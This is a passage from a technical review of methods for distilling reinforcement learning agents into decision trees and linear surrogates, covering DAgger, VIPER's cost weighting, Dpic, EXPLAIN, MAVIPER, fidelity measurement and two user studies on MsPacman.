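Only trees fitted to states the surrogate reached solved all seven tasks, and trees fitted to other states never solved a task at a shallower depth. The difference was largest in LunarLander, where trees fitted to the agent's episodes failed at every depth, while a tree with three tests solved the task when the states came from trees or from random points.

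The depth-1 tree for MountainCar pushes the car right if $0.3072\,x - 34.55\,\dot{x} \le -0.1461$ and left otherwise. Near the bottom of the valley, this pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, much like the rule SILVER produced for a DQN. In one set of 100 episodes, a depth-1 tree averaged −104.11 and the agent −101.22. With continuous actions, the depth-1 tree averaged 94.22 and the agent 93.46.

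Some of the loop's advantage may come from having more attempts. Oblique trees vary a lot between random restarts, so Engelhardt and colleagues grew ten for each fit and kept the one with the highest return. The loop made 11 fits at each depth, so its best tree came from 110 candidates, compared with ten for the other schemes.

The advantage also nearly disappeared with ordinary trees, which are easier to read. Better states can't make up for a border between actions that the tree can't represent. In four of the seven tasks, these trees needed the same depth whether the states came from the agent's episodes or from the loop, and in two others they failed at depth 10 either way. In Pendulum, the seventh task, trees trained on the loop's states succeeded at depth 7, while those trained on the agent's episodes never did.

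*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of which states are labelled from the effect of having more labels. It trained students on the same number of teacher labels, 26,373, with the same number of training updates. The student succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes when the labelled states came from the teacher's trajectories, and in 87.8% when they came from a student's. Increasing the number of labels to 111,555 raised the success rate with the teacher's states to 78.8%, but DAgger reached 90.7% with that many labels. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round. The second and third rounds added 2.0 and 1.7 percentage points, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. The task was robotic retrieval of objects from clutter and the student wasn't a readable policy, so the sizes of these effects may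 not carry over to small trees.

Kohler and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger on a much larger scale, fitting roughly 40,000 surrogates, including trees, linear models and small networks. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the agent scores 1. DAgger did better than cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated walking and swimming robots. Typical scores were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on the control tasks and at most about a third on the robots. These scores pool all the kinds of surrogate, so they don't show how much trees in particular gain from DAgger.

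### Listing every state, or adding noise to visited ones

Some tasks are small enough to label completely. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turned a PPO agent into a list of logical rules for a task with two rooms, a key and a door. He queried the agent in all 16,944 reachable states, so the rate at which the rules disagree with the agent can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. A short list of rules still can't fit every state equally well, so he gave more weight to states that the agent visits often. For tasks whose states he couldn't list, such as cart-pole, he used DAgger.

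In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) start from the states the agent visits in its episodes. They group these states with K-means, pick cluster centres uniformly at random, add noise to them, and query the agent at the resulting points. They prefer this to drawing points from the whole state space, because random sampling works poorly with many features. A region that the agent visits thousands of times may be reduced to one centre, so it no longer dominates the table. Unlike in SILVER, the clusters don't affect the labels. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on features scaled from 0 to 1. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call this small, but it moves a typical point by a noticeable part of each feature's range. They then run a DAgger loop.

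States that a surrogate reaches in the simulator are always possible, but states generated without running a policy may not be. In Pendulum, two of the features are the sine and cosine of the same angle, and two numbers drawn at random almost never form a valid pair. Engelhardt and colleagues drew the angle first and computed both features from it, but they warn that other tasks can have less obvious constraints.

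### Answers in states the agent doesn't know

The main objection to all these schemes is that they may query states in which the agent had little or no training. Training does not directly correct the network's output for states that never came up.

MountainCar has only two features, so Engelhardt and colleagues could plot their DQN's action for every position and velocity. The plot includes patches of "don't accelerate" and an area of "accelerate right" that the agent's episodes never enter. The random points included states from that area, so the trees learned partly wrong actions there. Engelhardt and colleagues attribute random sampling's poor result to this. Random sampling needed trees of depth 5, while the loop needed depth 1.

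The states a surrogate reaches are usually less remote, because it starts where the agent starts and drifts away one action at a time. The agent may even have encountered some of them during training. A cart-pole agent, for example, drops the pole many times early in training, so it has encountered tilted poles, although it may never have learned to bring one back upright. But familiarity alone doesn't make states useful. Engelhardt and colleagues also had the finished agent label states collected while it was still training, and they report that this variant was unsuccessful.

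Whether an arbitrary answer is a wrong label depends on what the surrogate is for. If the surrogate is supposed to describe the agent, the label is correct by definition. Somebody deciding whether to trust the agent would want to know that it pushes a falling pole the wrong way. But a small tree can't describe what the agent does in every situation, so the description needs a stated range, such as all the situations that can arise after someone bumps the cart.

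If the surrogate is supposed to be a good controller, the same label is a poor training target. DAgger's guarantee doesn't exclude this, because it only compares the surrogate with the agent. An agent that can't recover from mistakes makes $u$ large. If it always drops a pole that has tilted ten degrees, any mistake that lets the pole tilt that far loses the reward for the rest of the episode. With a simulator that can start from any state, it is easy to test whether the agent can recover by starting an episode in the doubtful state with the agent in control and measuring the return.

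The two purposes also conflict when a surrogate outperforms its agent. In MountainCar with continuous actions, the shallowest trees did best, and deeper trees copied the agent more closely, so their returns fell towards the agent's. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports students that outperformed a teacher whose training had only partly converged. One possible explanation it gives is that the teacher sampled its actions and sometimes chose poor ones, while the students were deterministic. Another is that the training data contained only states with a heavily loaded power line, so the students didn't use their capacity on calm periods. Both differences help in running a grid, but wherever a student does better by acting differently from the teacher, it describes the teacher inaccurately.

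### What someone needs in order to do this

| Source of the states | Query access to the agent | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's recorded episodes | not needed if the recorded actions will do | not needed |
| Random or noisy points | needed | not needed once the feature ranges or visited states are known |
| Every reachable state | needed | a model that can list the states |
| Surrogate's own episodes | needed | one in which the surrogate can act |

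Someone with only log files is limited to the first row. The last row is the most demanding because it requires letting early surrogates act, even though they perform badly. That is harmless in a game but unacceptable with a patient or a live power grid, so in practice it usually requires a simulator.

The loop also takes time. For cart-pole, Engelhardt and colleagues needed 187 seconds to fit and test trees of all ten depths on the agent's episodes, and 2,040 seconds with the loop. Vos and Verwer likewise describe extraction with VIPER, which uses a DAgger-style loop, as time-consuming and dependent on a good teacher. On a much larger scale, *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects, ran 33 rounds of DAgger and collected 70.6 million additional transitions. In each round, the teacher controlled the hand in half of the simulated worlds and the student controlled it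 in the other half. The teacher labelled the student's failed approaches and recoveries without taking over.

If the agent has a memory, a single state isn't enough for a query. The teacher in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), which plays air hockey with a robot, carries information from one step to the next. To label a student's episode, it has to process the whole sequence of observations and the student's commands, updating its memory at each step. Each label is the action the teacher would have taken after that history. Separate episodes were collected for each type of student, since different students get into different situations.

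Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, ran the loop on a physical cart instead of a simulator. The cart carries a metal rod that starts out hanging down. A full episode lasts 100 seconds, and the rod then needs 90 seconds to come to rest. Each of the ten rounds took up to 2.6 hours, because it tested ten trees for five episodes each.

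The agent kept the rod upright for most of each episode, so its recordings contained few examples of the swing-up, and trees fitted to complete episodes never learned to raise the rod. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore kept only the first 350 of each episode's 1,000 steps, but the first round of trees still rarely got the rod upright. By iteration 7, the best tree averaged 7,595, compared with 7,139 for the agent. This is weak evidence that the tree outperformed the agent, because the tree was the best of many candidates and its average comes from five episodes, while the agent's comes from 100 episodes with a standard deviation of about 1,500. The result does show that the loop can bring a tree up to the agent's level on real hardware. Even after pruning, though, the tree had 497 tests, each on a weighted sum of features, far too many for a person to read.

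## Weighting labels by the cost of a mistake

A tree learner that counts every disagreement as one mistake adds tests to fit labels that hardly affect the return. In the cart-pole example, a wrong push lowers the return by 1 when the pole is upright and by 397 when it is leaning, but the learner counts both equally. Trees fitted this way can get very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) counts disagreements equally and fits one tree to 100,000 rows for each of several agents. Each tree has about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20.

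Suppose a small tree has room for one more split. One candidate would correct 30 mistakes that each lose 0.1 points of return, and another would correct two mistakes that each lose 10 points. Counting all mistakes equally favours the first split, even though it would save only 3 points and the second would save 20.

VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, gives each state a weight:

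$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

$V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the return from following its policy from state $s$ onward. The second term is the value of the worst available action. A state with two actions valued at 10 and 9.9 has a weight of 0.1. A state with actions valued at 10 and 0 has a weight of 10, so it counts a hundred times as much as the first. The label is still the agent's action in both states.

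### VIPER line by line

```
D = an empty table
surrogate 0 = the agent itself
for i = 1 to N:
    run surrogate i-1 for M episodes
    add every state it reaches to D, with the agent's action
    draw a new table D' from D, picking rows in proportion to w(s)
    fit tree i to D' with CART
return the tree that does best in validation
```

Without the line that draws D', this is DAgger.

The tree learner counts every row equally, so instead of using a weighted loss, Bastani and colleagues resample the table, drawing each row with probability proportional to its weight. If 100 rows have weight 0.1 and one row has weight 10, the weights add up to 20, so each draw picks the single row with probability one half, and a new table of 101 rows holds about 50 copies of it. On average, the number of mistakes on the new table is proportional to the weighted mistakes on the old one. Any one resampled table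 adds noise, because it omits many of the low-weight rows. Kohler and colleagues instead store the weight as a third entry in each row and fit the surrogate to the weighted table.

For agents without action values, such as PPO agents, Bastani and colleagues set $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This is justified by a theory in which an agent's probabilities are proportional to the exponential of its action values. The logarithm then equals the action value minus a constant that is the same for every action in a given state, and this constant cancels in the weight.

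If the agent takes its most probable action, the weight becomes the logarithm of the highest probability divided by the lowest. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a weight of 0.41, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 4.6. But a PPO agent can give an action a very high probability even when the choice has little effect on the return. A single unlikely action can also make the weight large. In the earlier maze example, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.01, up is only slightly more probable than right, yet the state gets a weight of 3.8 because moving down is so unlikely.

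### The bound beside DAgger's

DAgger's bound charges every disagreement the same amount $u$, the most that one wrong action can cost. VIPER's theory starts from the exact cost. If the surrogate takes one action and the agent then takes over, the loss is $V(s) - Q(s, \hat\pi(s))$. Adding this up over the states in the surrogate's own episodes gives exactly the difference in return:

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\bigr].$$

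Each term is zero where the two policies agree and at most $w(s_t)$ where they disagree. The total loss is therefore at most $T$ times the average weighted error, where an agreement counts as 0 and a disagreement as $w(s)$.

For the loop as a whole, the two guarantees are

$$\text{DAgger: } J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1), \qquad \text{weighted: } J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le T\,\varepsilon^w_N + O(1).$$

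Here $\varepsilon^w_N$ is the average weighted loss of the best policy in the family on the pooled states. The weights inside $\varepsilon^w_N$ replace the factor $u$. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the agent in 1% of the states it reaches over 500 steps, and every disagreement is in an upright-pole state with weight 1. The weighted bound is $500 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 5$, while DAgger's is 1,985 because $u$ has to be large enough for the leaning-pole states too. If all the disagreements are in leaning-pole states instead, both bounds are 1,985.

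The weighted guarantee holds after about as many rounds as DAgger's. It covers Q-DAgger, the general form of the algorithm, but like DAgger's, it doesn't extend to trees.

### A policy that agrees more and earns less

Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which counting disagreements selects the wrong policy. In a version with 19 cells in a row, numbered −9 to 9, each run starts at cell 0 and lasts at most 30 steps. Going down from cell −8 leads to a prize of 30, and cell 9 holds a prize of 29.5. Cell −9 is a dead end. The agent walks left to cell −8 and goes down. The surrogate must either always go left or always go right.

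| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the agent | 1 of 10 cells | 9 of 10 cells |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| True cost of the disagreements | 30 | 0.5 |
| Sum of VIPER's weights over the disagreements | 30 | 270 |

"Always left" matches the agent exactly until cell −8, where it moves past the prize. "Always right" disagrees with the agent almost everywhere, but its first eight disagreements lose no reward, because the agent could still turn back and reach the larger prize in time. Only the last step, into cell 9, reduces the reward, by 0.5.

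The last row of the table, which is not in the proof, shows a problem with VIPER's weights. An unavailable action ends the episode with no reward. Going down is unavailable in cells 0 to 8, so the worst action in each of them loses 30 in reward, and VIPER would use 30 as the weight. "Always left" is then again the better policy by the weighted count. The proof uses the reward that the surrogate's action actually loses, whereas VIPER weights every disagreement as if the surrogate had chosen the worst action. The two weights are equal when there are only two actions. With more actions, VIPER's weight can be far too high. For example, action values of 10, 9.9 and 0 give a weight of 10 even if the surrogate only confuses the first two actions.

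### Pong, cart-pole and what the solver proved

The clearest test of the weight is on Atari Pong. The agent was a DQN that played from screen images and won by the maximum score of 21. The trees used seven features, such as the ball's position and velocity. Bastani and colleagues fitted trees with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each return:

| Return | VIPER | DAgger |
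|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Both methods use the agent's labels and collect states with the surrogate, so the weighting probably explains the difference. The comparison covers only one agent on one game. The 769-node tree, which has 384 tests, is too large to read in full.

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because a program can prove properties of them. For the Pong tree, they calculated how far the features of a given state can change before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five states, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree. For a neural network on the same features, a standard verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. These calculations establish that the tree's action is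 stable near the five states, but they don't establish that the tree wins.

Bastani and colleagues could prove a stronger result for a toy version of Pong, with one paddle at the bottom and walls elsewhere, because they knew its equations of motion. VIPER's 31-node tree had a perfect average return in the tests, surviving all 250 steps as the agent did. A solver then found a flaw that the tests had missed. From a starting position near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The agent's original network did not make this mistake, although it may make others. Either adding one condition at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the problem. For both repairs, the solver proved that the controller never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with enough vertical speed.

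In a version of cart-pole where the cart also has to move right, a tree with a single test earned the full 200 points. The solver used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole controller returns the pole upright after a small disturbance, but neither the agent nor its tree had this property. They proved it for another three-node tree, with linear formulas in its leaves, which they fitted to a controller computed from the equations of motion instead of a reinforcement learning agent.

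For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned 4,014 points and its PPO agent earned 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, so cost weighting doesn't always make an agent's behaviour fit into a small tree.

### Charging each action its own cost

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that VIPER only separates right actions from wrong ones. Their method, Dpic, charges each action what it costs, which is the negative of its *advantage*:

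$$-A(s,a) = V(s) - Q(s,a).$$

Suppose two states end up in the same leaf, with these values for three actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 10 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Second state | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Total cost in the leaf | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |

The agent takes action 1 in the first state and action 3 in the second. VIPER gives both states a weight of 10, so it assigns the leaf one of these two actions, which is a bad mistake in the other state. Dpic assigns action 2, which the agent takes in neither state but which is nearly as good as the agent's action in both.

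When the same action has the lowest total cost on both sides of every possible split, no split lowers the total, so total cost can't be used to choose between them. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore score splits by the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly the costs are spread over the actions.

Li, Yu and colleagues fit Dpic to the agent's own episodes, without DAgger's loop. On cart-pole, where the maximum return was 200, using costs alone gave an average return of 17.8 with a limit of three nodes, compared with 175.7 for behaviour cloning. With 31 nodes, costs alone gave 199.2 and cloning 190.0. They explain that a small tree drifts away from the agent's states, so costs measured on those states are a poor guide. Adding a fixed penalty $\alpha$ for each disagreement with the agent raises the three-node tree's average return to 175.7, the same as cloning.

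VIPER's weight also did poorly without the loop. In tests of six tree sizes on each of three control tasks, resampling by this weight gave a lower return than plain behaviour cloning in 13 of the 18 cases, a higher return in three and the same return in two. On Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80, VIPER without the loop scored −7.6, compared with 21.0 for Dpic.

The corridor robot example suggests why. At an offset of one cell, failing to move left does almost no harm if the agent takes over at the next step, so the few rows there get a small weight. The same mistake does serious harm at an offset of two, but the agent's episodes contain no rows there, and weighting can only rebalance the states already in the table.

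Dpic's own lead is harder to judge. One of its variants had the highest return in 15 of the 18 cases, but Dpic had four variants, and Li, Yu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from five values based on the return.

*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same kind of cost to a tree that decides when to lower the quality of a language model service under heavy demand. The objective weights the value lost through the tree's action in each state by how often that state occurs. The teacher is a policy computed by dynamic programming from a model of the service, rather than a trained agent.

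### A linear surrogate from data collected once

A tree has to choose one action per leaf, but a logistic model can shift probability gradually. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use this to fit linear surrogates by gradient ascent. Up to constant factors, their method, EXPLAIN, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \eta \sum_a \bigl(\hat\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

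over states from the agent's trajectories. The first part rewards the surrogate for choosing actions that the agent values highly. The second is behaviour cloning, and $\eta$ sets its strength.

Suppose three actions in a state have values 10, 9.9 and 0, and the agent chooses the first. Their advantages are 0, −0.1 and −10. If the surrogate gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first part is −1.04. Moving the third action's 0.1 to the second action raises it to −0.05. Then moving the second action's 0.5 to the first action would add only another 0.05, so the first part only weakly favours that change.

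EXPLAIN collects the agent's trajectories once and doesn't put the surrogate in control during fitting. But each stored row must include the value of every action, and the cloning part also requires the agent's probabilities. A log of only states and actions isn't enough unless someone can still run the agent's network on the logged states.

Dispoto and colleagues derive the two parts from a lower bound on the surrogate's return. The bound subtracts

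$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\|\hat\pi - \pi\|_\infty^2,$$

where the norm is the largest total difference between the two policies' probabilities in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is 495,000. A total difference of 0.02 in a single state already makes the penalty 198, while the largest possible discounted return is 100. The experiments replace this factor with an $\eta$ of 0.01 or 0.001 and the largest difference with a sum of squares. The theory explains why both parts belong in the objective, but it doesn't guarantee the results.

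In the first experiment, the task was to balance a pendulum on a cart using 100 numbered actions. Dispoto and colleagues passed the action through a sine function, so that many numbers produced the same force. With 3, 5 or 10 trajectories, the advantage part raised the average return above that of cloning alone and reduced its variation. The task suits the method because cloning penalises the surrogate for choosing a different number even when the force is identical. On mountain car with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, cloning alone was enough.

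They also fitted a linear policy to an agent that traded a financial asset. The policy's weights amount to buying when the best bid is for a larger quantity than the best offer, and selling when it is for a smaller one. This rule is easy to check and makes sense to a trader, but it is profitable only because the simulation had no transaction costs.

### Several agents acting together

When several agents act at once, the harm from one agent's mistake depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of extending VIPER to this setting. The simpler one, IVIPER, fits each agent's tree separately while the other agents keep their neural networks. The weight depends on how much worse the agent's worst action is than its usual one, given the other agents' actions.

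The trees may then fail when they act together, because each one learned to work with networks. MAVIPER has all the trees act together and averages each row's weight over the other agents' possible actions. It grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before each split, it predicts for each row whether the other trees will eventually match their agents' actions, and drops the rows where too few of them will.

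In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets while an opponent tried to find out which target was real. Against a range of opponents, with trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded about 77% of the time, IVIPER's 33% and trees fitted by behaviour cloning 24%. MAVIPER's two defenders mostly used features of different targets, so they split up. Both of IVIPER's defenders relied mainly on features of the real target, which can reveal to the opponent which one it is. Removing either the new weight or the prediction step made MAVIPER worse. All three methods did about equally well for the opponent, which acts alone.

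### Wrong values and neglected states

All these methods rely on the agent's estimates of its action values. The weight depends on the value of the worst action, which a trained agent rarely takes, so the estimate may be inaccurate. If the true values are 10 and 0 but the network outputs 10 and 9.5, the weight is 0.5 instead of 10, and the state appears in the resampled table a twentieth as often as it should.

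Random errors in the estimated action values also inflate the weights of states where the choice of action matters little, especially in games with many actions. Suppose all actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates then averages 1.1 with two actions and 3.6 with 18. With a simulator, one can check a doubtful weight by taking each action from the same state, letting the agent continue and measuring the return.

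Not every agent supplies usable values. Kohler and colleagues ran the weighted loop only with DQN agents because PPO agents lack a Q-function, although VIPER's log-probabilities could have replaced it. On four Atari games, weighted DAgger did better than unweighted DAgger, but the surrogates still performed well below their agents on average.

A weighted fit can also use up splits on states that the finished tree's policy never visits. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that this kept VIPER's trees from being the best possible for their size. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, write that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the agent well.

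Even with perfect values, weighting makes the surrogate less like the agent in states where a mistake matters little. Suppose one leaf contains 100 upright-pole states labelled "left", each with a weight of 1, and one leaning-pole state labelled "right", with a weight of 397. The leaf will output "right", which differs from the agent's action in 100 of the 101 states. This is sensible for a controller that has to keep the pole up, but it misleads anyone who reads the leaf to learn what the agent does with an upright pole.

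## How likeness to the agent is measured

A leaf that gives the wrong action for 100 upright poles in order to save one falling pole hardly lowers the return, so the return won't reveal the difference. Fidelity will, provided that upright poles are among the states over which someone averages it. To make that choice visible, fidelity can be written with a state distribution $d$:

$$F_d = \sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

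where $d(s)$ is the share of the set that state $s$ makes up. The usual candidates for $d$ are the states the agent visits, the states the surrogate visits when it is in control, and points drawn evenly from the range of each feature.

### One tree on two sets of states

The surrogate is again the three-line cart-pole tree, and the rule "push right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$" stands in for the agent. Suppose the agent keeps the pole within 0.02 radians of upright and turning at less than 0.3 radians per second, with its states spread evenly over that range. The tree pushes right everywhere in this range, because it pushes left only at angles of −0.02 or below, or at turning speeds of −0.30 or below. The agent pushes right in exactly half of the range, so fidelity on the agent's states is 50%.

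Now draw states evenly from a much wider range, with angles up to 0.2 radians and turning speeds up to 1 radian per second in either direction. The two policies differ in three regions:

| Region | Tree | Agent | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning left by more than 0.02, swinging back quickly | left | right | 15.1% |
| Angle between −0.02 and 0.10, turning speed between −0.30 and $-3\theta$ | right | left | 2.7% |
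| Leaning right by more than 0.10, swinging back quickly | left | right | 1.9% |

Fidelity on this set is about 80%. Neither policy has changed, but one number suggests a fair imitation and the other a coin flip.

Agreement is sometimes higher in the states the agent visits than in those the surrogate visits. The corridor robot's first surrogate, which always goes straight, agreed with its agent in 92% of the agent's states and 34% of its own. If the three offsets from the centre are weighted equally, agreement is 33%, because the two choose the same action at only one offset.

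Testing on the states the agent visits measures how well the surrogate describes the agent's normal behaviour. Testing on the states the surrogate visits measures whether it would keep matching the agent's actions once in control, and the bound $uT\varepsilon$ requires the error rate on these states. An even sample of states also covers unusual situations, but it may consist largely of states that neither policy reaches.

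Qian and Zhao use the definition from Li and colleagues, who average agreement over a set called $S$. Elsewhere in the paper, $S$ stands for all possible states, which nobody can list for an Atari game. The charts show averages over 100 episodes, but Qian and Zhao don't say whether the agent or the surrogate was playing. It is also unclear whether every episode counts equally or every state does. If one episode has 1,000 steps at 90% agreement and another has 100 steps at 50%, the average is 70% over episodes and 86% over states.

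Qian and colleagues (2026) also don't say which states they used to measure fidelity. Their full tree for the DQN agent on LunarLander has a fidelity of 78.0%. A tree with no size limit can reproduce its training data almost perfectly, so they probably measured fidelity on other states, which could come from new episodes run by either the agent or the tree.

### The score of a policy that never changes its action

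The corridor surrogate's 92% sounds good until one notices that it ignores the state altogether. The agent goes straight in 92% of its states, so any policy that always goes straight gets 92%. A fidelity score needs this figure beside it as a baseline. If $m$ is the share of states in which the agent takes its most common action, then

$$\frac{F - m}{1 - m}$$

is the share of the remaining agreement that the surrogate achieves. It is 0 for the corridor surrogate and 1 for a perfect copy.

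The Atari A2C agents of Qian and colleagues are the extreme case because they always repeat one action. For them, $m = 1$ and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Any surrogate fitted to such an agent has a fidelity of 100%, but this is not evidence that the method works, because the agent's actions had no variation to learn.

The same problem arises in weaker form for agents that favour one action without always taking it. Qian and Zhao report a fidelity of 82.9% for the logistic surrogate of their PPO agent on MsPacman. If the agent took its most common action in half of the states, the surrogate would have achieved 66% of the possible improvement over a baseline that always chooses that action. If the agent took it in 80% of the states, the figure would be 15%. Qian and Zhao print ten boundary points for this agent, and seven are labelled with action 6, so always choosing 6 would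 score 70% on those ten. These points may not resemble the states behind the 82.9%, but they show that the baseline, which neither paper reports, could be high.

Another remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each of the agent's actions and average the results, so that rare actions count as much as common ones. Rare actions are often the important ones, as in a corridor or when a pole is falling. The corridor surrogate agrees with the agent in all of the "straight" states and none of the "left" states, so its average is 50%.

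When an agent samples its actions, the agreement rate also needs an upper reference point. If the agent pushes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, two independent samples of its action match only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A surrogate that always pushes left matches the agent's sampled action 60% of the time, which is more often than a second sample from the agent would. For such agents, it makes more sense to compare action probabilities.

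### High agreement with a low return, and the reverse

Both papers report surrogates whose fidelity is a poor guide to their return:

| Game and agent | Surrogate | Fidelity | Return compared with the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO (2025) | logistic | 82.9% | noticeably lower |
| RoadRunner, DQN (2025) | tree | 54.7% | slightly higher |
| LunarLander, DQN (2026) | tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
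| LunarLander, DQN (2026) | logistic | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both surrogates imitate the same agent. The tree differs from the agent in 22% of states and the logistic model in 27%, yet the logistic model earns more than four times as much as the tree.

Some mismatch between fidelity and return is expected, because fidelity counts disagreements without weighting them by how much return each one loses. In an extreme example from the VIPER paper, a policy for a row of cells agrees with the agent in nine of ten cells and earns nothing. In a less artificial case, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) compared two cart-pole trees with similar fidelity and very different returns.

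Errors also compound. If a surrogate disagrees with the agent in 22% of the agent's states, and the disagreements are independent, it has only a 0.7% chance of choosing the same actions as the agent for 20 steps. A LunarLander episode usually lasts much longer than that, so the surrogate spends nearly the whole flight on a different path from the agent's. If the 78.0% agreement was measured on the agent's states, it doesn't describe that part of the flight.

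In games with many actions, fidelity can also be too strict. Atari games can treat "left" and "left and fire" as separate actions, so choosing one instead of the other counts as a disagreement even when the fire button has no effect. This may be partly why a RoadRunner tree with a fidelity of 54.7% could slightly outperform its agent. Merging actions that lead to the same next screen and recomputing fidelity would test this explanation. A fidelity of 54.7% would be close to chance in a game with two equally common actions, but choosing at random among RoadRunner's 18 actions would match the agent only 5.6% of the time.

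Qian and Zhao conclude that fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the agent, not how well it performs the task. Qian and colleagues make return their primary measure and use fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. That ranking is right for choosing a controller, but fidelity should come first when the aim is to explain an agent, because a surrogate can achieve a high return through behaviour that the agent doesn't have.

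### When the surrogate beats its agent

If two deterministic policies took the same action in every state that either of them reached, they would have the same expected return. So any real difference in return, in either direction, proves that they behave differently somewhere. When returns lie between 0 and $R$, the difference even gives a minimum for how often. As in the argument for behaviour cloning, the expected returns can differ by at most $R$ times the share $\rho$ of episodes with a disagreement, so

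$$\rho \ge \frac{|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi)|}{R}.$$

If a cart-pole agent averages 400 points and its surrogate averages the full 500, the two must act differently in at least 20% of episodes. The same minimum applies to a surrogate averaging 300, since a 100-point gap is an equal departure from the agent in either direction.

The logistic surrogate that earns 198.4% of its DQN agent's return is therefore useful for landing a spacecraft, but its rules may not show why the agent lands badly, because a policy that does twice as well may not have the same fault.

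The 198.4% is probably less impressive than it looks, because the DQN agent's own return was probably small. If the PPO agent earned 200 points, the level that counts as solving the task, then, by the estimate from the linear surrogates' crashes, the DQN agent earned about 35, its logistic surrogate 70 and its tree 16. In LunarLander, the lander loses 100 points for a crash and earns 100 for a safe landing, so the gap between the two surrogates would be explained if the logistic one landed safely in about a quarter more of the episodes. Differences of a few percent, such as the PPO tree's 102.7% on RoadRunner, could easily be due to chance.

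Equal returns don't establish likeness either, since very different policies can earn a perfect score on cart-pole.

### Two studies with human participants

Qian and Zhao tested whether people can use the surrogate, which neither fidelity nor return measures. They recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues describe a study with 50 participants and almost the same design. Both studies tested only a decision tree fitted to the PPO agent, and only on MsPacman. Participants received the tree and the feature values of four states, and had to work out which action the tree would take in each. The researchers recorded the time per answer, the share of correct answers, and a final trust rating from 1 to 5, where 5 meant relying fully on the tree's decisions. Both papers also describe a task in which participants watched pairs of gameplay clips, one with the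 agent in control and one with the surrogate, and rated how much they trusted each.

Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and ratings but do not state averages in the text. Even perfect scores would show little about the agent, because an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output. If someone randomly swapped all the labels in the tree, participants would follow the branches just as accurately. The question tests whether people can trace a path through a small tree, and participants had no information about whether the tree matches the agent.

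The study also can't show which kinds of surrogate people find easier, because all 200 answers, four from each of fifty people, were about the same four states and the same tree. It had no comparison group with a logistic model or with no surrogate. High trust ratings are welcome only if the policy is reliable, so interpreting them requires a measurement of how well the policy performs.

To test understanding, researchers would ask people to predict the *agent's* action in states they hadn't seen before. Some participants would use the surrogate, and others would only watch the agent play. If the surrogate were unfaithful, researchers would see its users make wrong predictions.

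### Which tree the 50 participants saw

There is a further problem with the larger study. Qian and colleagues write that they based the four questions on the PPO tree printed in their paper. The features and numbers don't fit that tree:

| | Features | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| The four questions (2026) | 2, 4 and 12 | 6,909.615, 2,007.798 and 15,111.683 |
| Path traced through the printed tree (2026) | 13, 7 and 11 | thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08 |
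| Path traced through the earlier tree (2025) | 12, 4 and 2 | thresholds of 14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608 |

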